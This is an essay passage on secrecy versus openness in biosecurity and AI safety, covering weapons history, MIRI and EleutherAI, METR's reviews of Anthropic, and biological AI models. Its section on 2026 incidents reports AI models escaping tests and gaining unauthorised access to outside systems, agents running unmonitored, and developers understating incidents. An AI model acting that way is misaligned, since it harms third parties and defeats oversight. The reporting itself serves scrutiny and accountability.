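When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. But it published the weights first and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The report should have come first, because nobody can withdraw the model once its weights are public. Zuckerberg has also suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but Meta is keeping its own, Muse Wonder, secret.

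The case for open models doesn't depend on Zuckerberg's sincerity. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, called his August essay self-serving but agreed with him that open-source AI protects people against concentrated power.

### Telling a motive from an excuse

The most useful evidence of motive is a decision that goes against the interests of whoever makes it. Anthropic gave up general sales of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it thought the model was too good at finding software flaws. It gained publicity and grateful partners, but a company that cared only about revenue would more likely have sold the model. OpenAI had less to lose by withholding GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no service to sell. The flu researchers who stopped their own experiments for a year in 2012 also made a real sacrifice, although they may partly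 have hoped to avoid regulation.

By contrast, when California's health department withheld the sequence of a botulinum toxin in 2013, its researchers also kept a lead over other laboratories. Their safety concerns may well have been sincere, but withholding the sequence is weaker evidence of that because they benefited from it.

A company's willingness to lose money over a policy is an imperfect test of its sincerity, because a rich company might accept a loss this year to win a rule that keeps out competitors for the next ten, and a sincere sacrifice can be made for a mistaken reason. It also helps to check whether releasing what the company withholds would increase the danger, which disclosing GPT-4's size would not, and whether the company gives the same reason when it no longer benefits. A closed developer that is sincere about safety should be willing to let independent researchers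 test its models and to publish weights once better open models make them harmless, and a sincere open developer should be willing to cancel an unsafe release.

Meta may provide such a test. Zuckerberg has promised that an independent board will approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The test would come the first time the board objects to a model that Meta wants to publish.

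## Past harm and the habits of the two safety communities

A safety argument is easier to believe once the danger has hurt someone. Biosecurity specialists can point to governments that built biological weapons and to anthrax letters that killed people, whereas the harms debated over GPT-2 in 2019 were mostly hypothetical. Experience with real adversaries may have made biosecurity specialists cautious about sharing information in a way that AI researchers had no similar reason to be.

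### Weapons programmes and the Convention

In the 1930s and 1940s the Japanese army killed thousands of people in China with biological weapons and in experiments on prisoners. The United States later gave the scientists responsible immunity from prosecution in return for their data, and kept the deal secret. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also had their own biological weapons programmes. They classified the results as they did other military research, while microbiologists outside the programmes continued to publish.

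President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It does not restrict publication, and its tenth article commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes.

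The Convention also has no inspectors, so countries have to judge each other by what they can see, and a secret laboratory looks suspicious even if its work is defensive. The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. In 1986 the Convention's members agreed to exchange information each year about their high-containment laboratories and to encourage scientists to publish research related to the Convention.

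The worst known offenders gave diplomats a reason to want more openness, because a state programme with its own scientists gains relatively little from one more published paper but a great deal from keeping its work secret.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Security officials now had to worry about attacks by a small group or even one person, as well as by foreign armies. In early 2002 the US government began withdrawing thousands of old technical documents on biological and chemical weapons from public access. The Fink committee and the journal editors' statement of 2003 followed.

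However, the attack was weak evidence that published research was dangerous. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at an army laboratory, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the skill, equipment and bacteria because of his job, so journals could not have prevented the attack by rejecting papers.

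An earlier attack had affected publication more directly. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials did not publish a full scientific account until 1997, partly because they feared copycats. But secrecy had also protected the cult. Investigators learned the cause only after one of the cult's leaders publicly asked for an inquiry into its laboratory, according to a guide to dangerous biological information by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish on the Effective Altruism Forum.

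### How specialists handle dangerous information

Biosecurity specialists decide many of these questions informally, before anyone writes a paper. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 of them on information hazards. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophic pandemics. Some but not all of the 11 belong to the movement.

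Biosecurity experts usually tell different people different amounts about a risk. One would give national security officials the details, describe the risk more generally to other biosecurity specialists, and perhaps not mention deliberate misuse to the public at all. Another thinks hard before sharing information with anyone who lacks the power to act on it or can't be discreet.

Some people in biosafety are reluctant even to name a threat. One expert points out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. He or she thinks that in biology, too, the most dangerous information is sometimes the fact that a harm is possible. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons grew out of American worry about them, which gives this fear some support. Another expert complains of colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly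 how to misuse it.

Newcomers get especially cautious advice. Crawford and colleagues report that non-experts are told to stay away from the topic because speculating about powerful weapons might inspire terrorists. Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian, who both work in biosecurity, wrote guidance for reading groups and people entering the field after repeatedly giving the same advice. The guidance at least gives beginners something to consult besides an older colleague's disapproval, though Alexanian says some specialists find it too cautious and others not cautious enough.

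In their guide, Crawford and colleagues distinguish ideas from the details of carrying them out, and malicious readers from careless ones. A careless reader may be a competent scientist who tries something a more careful colleague had decided against. They also warn that information can become dangerous later. When scientists put the smallpox genome online, nobody could make a virus from a genetic sequence. The genome is still online now that people can order DNA.

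### Complaints from inside biosecurity

Several of the 11 experts think their field keeps too many secrets. When one of them entered biosecurity, it was surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because people would not say what it was. This expert thinks that a small group of similar people deliberating in private will overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and that outsiders who might have helped become resentful or start to doubt that the danger is real.

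Another expert makes the more serious charge that a few people have used worries about information hazards to accumulate "a great deal of power and influence". The expert says that on other subjects, where it was possible to check these people's reasoning, they made too many mistakes to deserve so much trust. The expert thinks their models of the threat probably contain severe errors that nobody outside the group has the information to find. This complaint is just as hard to check, because it is anonymous and names no one, but it is plausible that experts who cannot hear objections make more mistakes.

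The philosopher David Thorstad ran into this problem while writing a series of articles arguing that the risk of a biological catastrophe ending humanity may be lower than many effective altruists suppose. He asked senior figures exactly what the danger was. They said the details were an information hazard, and declined his suggestion that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent opinion. They may have been right about the hazard, but they were asking others to prioritize the risk on their word alone.

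Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed. One of the experts 80,000 Hours interviewed said the government gives the people who screen DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The screeners may then approve an order the government would want them to stop.

Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result and threw away their virus stocks without publishing anything. That protects people from those particular viruses, but the next laboratory to try the experiment gets no warning. In the early 1970s, by contrast, a student of Paul Berg, who later helped organise the Asilomar meeting, talked openly about an experiment her laboratory was planning with a virus that causes tumours in small animals. Another scientist heard about the plan and raised objections with Berg. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory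 had not fully thought through the dangers until then.

### AI safety researchers disagree about publishing

AI safety researchers were arguing about secrecy well before anyone could point to a serious accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had coined the term "information hazard", analysed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term, because it spreads useful technology. He worried about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. If every developer can see the others' science and code, the leader is only slightly ahead, and a developer that delays for safety may lose the race.

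Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of information. Openness about safety methods and a developer's goals seemed good on nearly any view, while openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race between developers tighter. In his argument, the danger comes from capable developers in a hurry and does not require a terrorist or a criminal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, went further in 2018. It made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explains that MIRI did this because it was trying to understand the basic concepts behind AI, and a better understanding might help people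 build more powerful systems as well as safer ones.

Soares illustrates the difficulty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers faster, so publishing a safety idea like this would carry little risk. Probability theory cannot by itself identify a cat in a photograph, but it was central to inventing programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and might need years to see where an idea led.

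Another reason was psychological. Researchers were reluctant to explore an idea they might have to publish until they had considered how others could misuse it. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks: fewer recruits, less criticism from outsiders, and donors who could not see what they were funding.

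At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its private research had largely failed to meet its leaders' hopes. Because MIRI never published the details, other researchers had little way to learn from the failure or to judge whether MIRI had given up too early.

EleutherAI, the collective that releases every component of its models, worried about some of the same dangers but came to the opposite conclusion. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had kept a copy of GPT-2 private in 2019. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), Leahy argued that safety researchers need to study the inner workings of a large model, which a company's API does not allow, and that few of them could afford to train one. Leahy also argued that other groups would soon build models like GPT-3 anyway, because OpenAI's paper had already shown that the approach worked. The argument applied to models of that size, and by 2023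 Leahy was campaigning for strict limits on more powerful ones.

MIRI and EleutherAI were partly talking about different things. A person could consistently support both MIRI's decision to hold back ideas that perhaps nobody else had and EleutherAI's decision to release a copy of something a company had already built.

### The incidents of 2026

AI, too, has now caused some documented harm. The best-known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI models escaped a test. In August, OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026).

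Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the open internet.

Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. It came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, so METR's involvement helped uncover the incident before METR had read the material. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

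In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

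None of this was as severe as the anthrax letters. It also differs in kind, because a developer or a government tester held the models, and no outsider had stolen or downloaded them. There are also signs of deliberate misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to use its models for biological weapons. But outsiders can't easily assess a blocked attempt, and the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about whether developers could control their own systems.

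Distrust of the developers grew as the facts came out. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, complain that OpenAI's early announcements made the Hugging Face episode look much less serious than METR's investigation later showed. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and gives this as one reason for his move to METR.

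### What METR saw and the public did not

Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that investigators should gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. In her view, it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" that a company is safe, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

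Cotra expects publication to help in several ways. Competitors seldom share safety methods privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn them mainly from each other's publications. Scientists outside the companies have less to gain from moving fast and might accept different trade-offs between speed and safety. Publishing more than a verdict would also expose a lazy or overly friendly evaluator. She accepts some limits. For example, METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not its code or prompts.

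METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what readers lose when the evidence is private. Anthropic wrote an internal version of the report and published a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

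Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Readers of the review know the examples exist, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted them correctly.

The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also depended on Anthropic. They worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

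In November Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

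*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public summary was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

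The difference mattered because Anthropic used the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is close to Bostrom's. If the removed passages would have helped competitors build more powerful models sooner, publishing them could have made the race worse. Such passages would also have been commercially valuable, so outsiders again can't tell how much safety motivated the redactions. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether it mattered to the conclusions, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement might not allow. Anthropic also volunteered some unflattering facts. Mowshowitz's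 *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, discusses several of them, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, and credits the company with disclosing more than it had to.

### Who is the secret being kept from?

Withholding instructions or model weights may stop people who cannot produce them themselves, such as a terrorist who cannot design a virus or a criminal who cannot train a model. If these people are the main danger, each publication needs a good reason, and it makes sense for specialists to be discreet.

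Keeping evidence from everyone else doesn't restrain a developer that is careless with its own model, because the developer already has the model. It also keeps people who might object from learning about the problem. The same was true of the Soviet weapons programme and of the laboratory that Berg's student talked about. If the danger is that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes, hiding the test results from the public doesn't make the system safer inside the company, where it runs first.

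AI safety researchers have reason to withhold some information. A model may learn from published material, so they may want to keep the exact contents of some tests out of its training data, even if they publish the results. A good description of how a model failed can also show a criminal how to make it fail again.

Still, the two concerns often apply to different things, so someone can want the weights kept secure because of outsiders and also want the evidence published because of insiders. Soares, who defended MIRI's secrecy in 2018, has since co-written a bestselling book to warn the public about AI. He has not necessarily changed his mind about secrecy, since MIRI was withholding research that might help people build AI, and the book is meant to persuade people not to build it.

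Biosecurity specialists have had less reason to make this distinction, because a description of a biological danger often contains most of what an attacker would want to know. An account of how a company failed to monitor its AI agents mainly embarrasses the company, whereas a detailed account of how a pathogen could cause a catastrophe gives an attacker part of a plan.

### Did past harm make biology cautious?

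Biologists' publications hardly changed after the attacks of 2001, which suggests that attacks did not make them secretive. In 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the genomes of pathogens stay freely available. Journals also went on publishing nearly everything, including the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thinks the advice on genomes is now out of date and would not publicise the sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens, but mainly because DNA has become so much easier to make, rather than because of any past attack.

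The 2001 anthrax letters changed who could handle dangerous samples and how much the US government spent on biodefence. They also led to the Fink committee, whose seven kinds of experiment of concern reappeared in the government's 2012 rules on dual-use research. The old weapons programmes probably explain much of what is on the official lists of dangerous pathogens, since anthrax, plague and smallpox were all made into weapons before regulators listed them.

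But the review of experiments grew out of the Asilomar conference, which was about accidents, and became stricter after the bird flu papers, the accidents of 2014 and COVID-19. Past attacks explain the habits of biosecurity specialists much better than those of biologists in general, most of whom have never faced an attacker and publish without expecting one.

Past harm explains the AI safety community's habits even less well. MIRI stopped publishing its research by default in 2018, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, although neither could point to an AI disaster. After models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, many safety researchers asked for more disclosure, because the events that had frightened them were happening inside AI companies.

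## Biological AI models, where both sets of norms apply

Biology and machine learning differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference led biologists to review experiments and AI researchers to argue about releasing model weights. AI models trained on biological data are a useful test because they have features of both fields. Anyone can copy such a model, just as they can copy other software, but the harm people fear from it is an outbreak of disease. Developers of these models have borrowed customs from both fields.

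### What the models do

Biological AI models learn patterns in DNA or proteins, which biologists write as long strings of letters, much as language models learn patterns in text. Some predict properties of an existing sequence, such as a protein's shape or whether a mutation will stop it working. Others design new sequences. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute developed with university and industry partners, can do both. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, does similar work with proteins.

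Scientists mostly want biological AI models for medicine. At the National Academies workshop on computational biology in 2025, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology said researchers now use them to design antibodies and parts of vaccines. Stuart thought the benefits currently outweighed the risks, because a dangerous design is only a hypothesis until someone makes and tests it in a laboratory.

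In September 2025, researchers posted a preprint about using AI to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that this does not show AI can design a pandemic virus. Little good data connects a virus's genes with how easily it spreads or how ill it makes people, and both also depend on the person or animal it infects. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, who was less reassured, told the workshop that a design tool can be useful without being fully accurate. Stuart agreed, because good software for filtering designs reduces the number that need laboratory tests.

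### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The Evo 2 team released its model openly in February 2025, but excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as people, animals and plants). The team said it wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons", according to Euronews (2026). EvolutionaryScale made a similar choice for ESM3-open, the version whose weights it published. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the company removed viral sequences and those of pathogens and toxins on the US government's control list.

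The developers published a working model, as open-source programmers would, but left out the knowledge they considered most dangerous, as the NSABB had asked the bird flu researchers to do. Neither field had a custom quite like this. The developers also acted much earlier than the NSABB could, removing the data before training, so there was no complete version of the model for someone to leak.

The filter made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Evo 2 also did poorly on viruses that infect humans. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its training data had included those viruses.

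Their team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore trained its own protein models with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Larger models made better predictions for viral proteins, but the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones. On other proteins they gained 99% as much, so the filter did little harm there.

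Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and the effect was easy to reverse. When the team trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins, they caught up with the unfiltered ones. This cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. These results suggest that filtering is a weak justification by itself. Filtering may still stop people who cannot retrain a model, and the cost of reversing it rose with the model's size.

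The tests measured predictions, though, and nobody has worked out how such scores relate to the danger of a real virus. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once and used a design that is relatively weak on viruses. They considered their conclusion a possible information hazard, but published it because they wanted others to develop better safeguards. They did not release the models, the withheld data or the code for the further training. OpenAI had similarly published some material and kept the rest back when it first announced GPT-2.

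### Biosecurity Data Levels

People can reverse a data filter only if they have the missing data, and most known viral sequences are free to download. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues therefore propose that governments control some of the data. The group includes Michael Imperiale, who sat on the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, and Thomas Inglesby, who estimated with Marc Lipsitch how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. More than 100 researchers had already called for data controls in general, though not for this particular scheme, after a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar.

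*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), describes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Each BDL keeps the controls of the one below and adds more. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
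| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who uses the data and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity, hardware keys and tracing marks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure computing system |
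| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the strictest identity checks |

The secure system for the top two levels is a "trusted research environment". Scientists run their programs on the data inside it but cannot take the data away, and operators check results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records in this way. For the most hazardous data, the system would also stop scientists from exporting the weights of any model they trained on it. A rule about biological data would therefore determine, before training began, that the weights of these models could not be released openly.

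Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would assign it a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check that level by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. The group included deadlines and appeals because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and researchers can rarely challenge their decisions.

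Unlike the gain-of-function policy of July 2026, the scheme would apply to every scientist, including those who receive no federal funding. If Congress did not act, NIH could write a first version for its own grantees.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier dual-use rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate, but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They know the definitions are too general to apply as they stand, and they want the board to replace them with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. The burden of the scheme would depend mostly on those lists, which do not exist yet.

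The scheme also covers only new data. The viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues used to reverse their filter are already public and would stay so, so the scheme would not fix the weakness they found. Its value depends on future data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, which Bloomfield and colleagues assume will matter most. They admit that some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach became good enough. Somewhat encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one group of viruses from their models' training had little effect on the others, which suggests that a model needs data on the particular viruses in question. However, they tested only sequences.

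### Objections from open science

COVID-19 is a difficult case for the scheme. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using laboratory data on the virus before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who broadly supports the scheme, argues that much of this data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would let experts lift the restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 those experts would have had to judge an uncertain threat quickly, perhaps before their panel had met. Automatically exempting every new human virus would avoid the delay, but nobody could restrict the data afterwards.

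The same academic, who sits on promotion committees, also says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to persuade them to give credit for open-source software, and that most would give none for a model released under managed access. A laboratory would also have to pay to run the service. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure platform, which would help with running costs but wouldn't give researchers credit towards promotion.

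Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* summarises a 2026 *Nature* feature on the wider argument. Some experts want strict gatekeeping, while others fear that badly designed safeguards would hold back research, especially in poorer places where scientists depend on free software to study disease. Many think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same tools can design treatments and diagnostic tests. Rosetta Commons is a network of laboratories that develops protein design software, so it has an interest in openness, but its summary also reports that researchers have often got round developers' restrictions.

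Several speakers at the 2025 workshop doubted that restrictions would work. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv said that restrictions usually only delay the spread of knowledge, and that removing a paper can draw attention to it. Stuart thought that withholding training data would make a model less useful for developing treatments, and that a determined attacker could retrain it on other data.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped write both papers on data levels, accepts that people can retrain a filtered model on data from the web, and sees this as a reason to control the data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Pannu says legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu answers people who think the danger is remote by arguing that forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been wrong, so it is worth preparing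 for the worst case without knowing when it might come.

Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, concedes that removing data already online would probably be futile and could harm public health. Yassif still supports controls because scientists have yet to produce most of the data future models will need. Delay is also more useful here than Sigurðsson's remark suggests, as long as someone uses the time to improve vaccines or screening.

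### Microsoft's screening study

In 2023 two Microsoft researchers found that open-source AI tools could redesign toxic proteins in ways that might evade the software DNA companies use to check orders. They worked entirely on computers. Over the next two years they and their partners told screening providers about the problem, and the providers improved their software before *Science* published the study in October 2025. The updated software caught many more of the redesigned proteins but still missed some.

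The published paper left out the most sensitive data and code. Scientists who want them must apply to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that considers who they are and why they need the material. In 2012 the NSABB wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers, but the experts who met in Geneva could not find a workable one.

Restricting the details to people who needed them was easier in 2025 than in 2012. IBBIS was willing to decide who should have the data, whereas in 2012 nobody was both willing and able to do so. The Microsoft team wanted the restriction, while Fouchier's team had only grudgingly agreed to cut details. The people who most needed Microsoft's data were a fairly small group who build or test screening software. By contrast, health officials in any country with H5N1 had some claim to the bird flu details and might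 have needed them urgently.

As in 2012, a knowledgeable scientist may be able to work out what is missing, because the Microsoft team built its system from tools anyone can download. Managed access therefore probably helped more by giving the screening companies time than by keeping a lasting secret. The study is also an imperfect precedent for the data levels, because much of the data at BDL-3 would resemble the bird flu results, with laboratories and health agencies in many countries asking for it.

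Editors have sometimes made smaller cuts without such a system. Kenneth Oye of MIT told the 2025 workshop about an editor at *Science* who received a paper on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. She consulted several experts and federal law enforcement, then limited what the journal printed.

Sean Ekins was one of the drug-discovery researchers who first considered misuse when a security conference invited them. His company used its drug-discovery software to test whether it would design molecules like known chemical weapons. Despite attempts to restrict the resulting article, it went online by mistake and stayed there for a month. Ekins said people later asked him to help them design such weapons. He described himself as "the oversight", because he owns the company, and he refused.

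### Computer work under the 2026 policy

The United States Government policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of making a virus dangerously more transmissible. It exempts purely computational research unless that research involves a country, institution or person of concern, so a biologist can still get federal money to train a model that predicts which changes would have that effect.

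The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies that will "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no power to stop a project or delay the release of a model.

The exemption for computer simulations makes sense for biosafety, because a simulation cannot infect anyone. It makes less sense for biosecurity, because one person could train the model and another could make the virus. The policy would cover a careful federal grantee who wanted to do both, but the person making the virus might work in a private or foreign laboratory that American grant rules do not reach.

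The government has other reasons to leave computational work alone. The White House launched its Genesis Mission in late 2025 to build AI systems from large scientific datasets, and a US commission's report, *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, calls biological data especially important for realising AI's potential. It would be awkward to promote such models as a national priority while asking every developer for a safety review.

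The policy may still affect some training data indirectly. The experiments that best reveal what makes a virus dangerous could count as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, so grant terms could limit who sees the results. An agency would then have some control over the most sensitive data, but only case by case and only for research it funds.

### What each explanation would predict

Developers typically publish the weights of biological models. The University of Washington, for example, released RFdiffusion3, a faster version of its protein design tool, as open-source software in December 2025, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Biological models are usually smaller than leading chatbots, so more people can run and retrain them. Scientific American reports that others have already adapted the model behind the AI-designed bacteriophages for new tasks.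 If the ease of reproducing published work determined what people withheld, developers would keep the weights of these models private.

Developers may be relying on the difficulty of the laboratory work that a model's users would still have to do. Rosetta Commons reports that in tests of proteins redesigned to evade screening, simple proteins often still worked but enzymes did not. A developer who considered both how easy it is to copy a model and how hard the laboratory work is might well publish the model without its most dangerous knowledge, as the Evo 2 team did. The explanation therefore fits Evo 2 fairly well, but it doesn't fit developers who kept human viruses in their training data.

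Whether disclosure helps defenders predicts more of what happened. Companies can update DNA screening software, and the Microsoft team acted much as security researchers do, warning the companies first and publishing after they had improved their software. No company can update people's immune systems in the same way, and the Evo 2 team left data on human viruses out of the model's training. But vaccine developers are defenders too, and the exclusion makes the model less useful to them. It makes sense only if attackers would have gained more from the missing data than vaccine developers lost.

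Normally, nobody outside a project can block its release, which should lead to openness and to inconsistent decisions. The decisions have been inconsistent. The developers of Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viruses, kept human viruses in its training data and judged the risk low, partly because they made up only 0.2% of the viruses there. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose developers also included human pathogens, on the grounds that the models analyse sequences and do not generate them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model built specifically for virology. None of these teams needed outside approval, though each may have been right about its own model.

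The Evo 2 and ESM3 teams left data out even though nobody required them to, so the absence of a gatekeeper cannot explain their restraint. Pannu has said that developers are making their "best guess" because they have no expert guidance on which data are risky.

Most academic developers have a career incentive to be open, because they get credit for code and weights that others can use. At the 2025 workshop, Feilim Mac Gabhann, of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, said that 98% of published studies in computational science share their code. Companies can sell access instead, and when EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in 2024 it published only the smallest version. These incentives explain who released weights, but not why developers left viruses out of their training data. The National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes that the most competitive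 AI systems learn from all the data available, so leaving data out puts an academic or a company at a disadvantage.

No one is known to have caused an outbreak with a biological AI model. The Evo 2 team still excluded some data from training in 2025, which shows that people can become cautious before a disaster. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for a layered defence before AI-enabled biological weapons prove effective.

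Older harm may still have influenced the decision through the people involved. Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, both later helped write the data-level proposal. Pannu works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where her job includes considering deliberate misuse. A team with no biosecurity specialist might have published the same model without removing the viruses from its training data.
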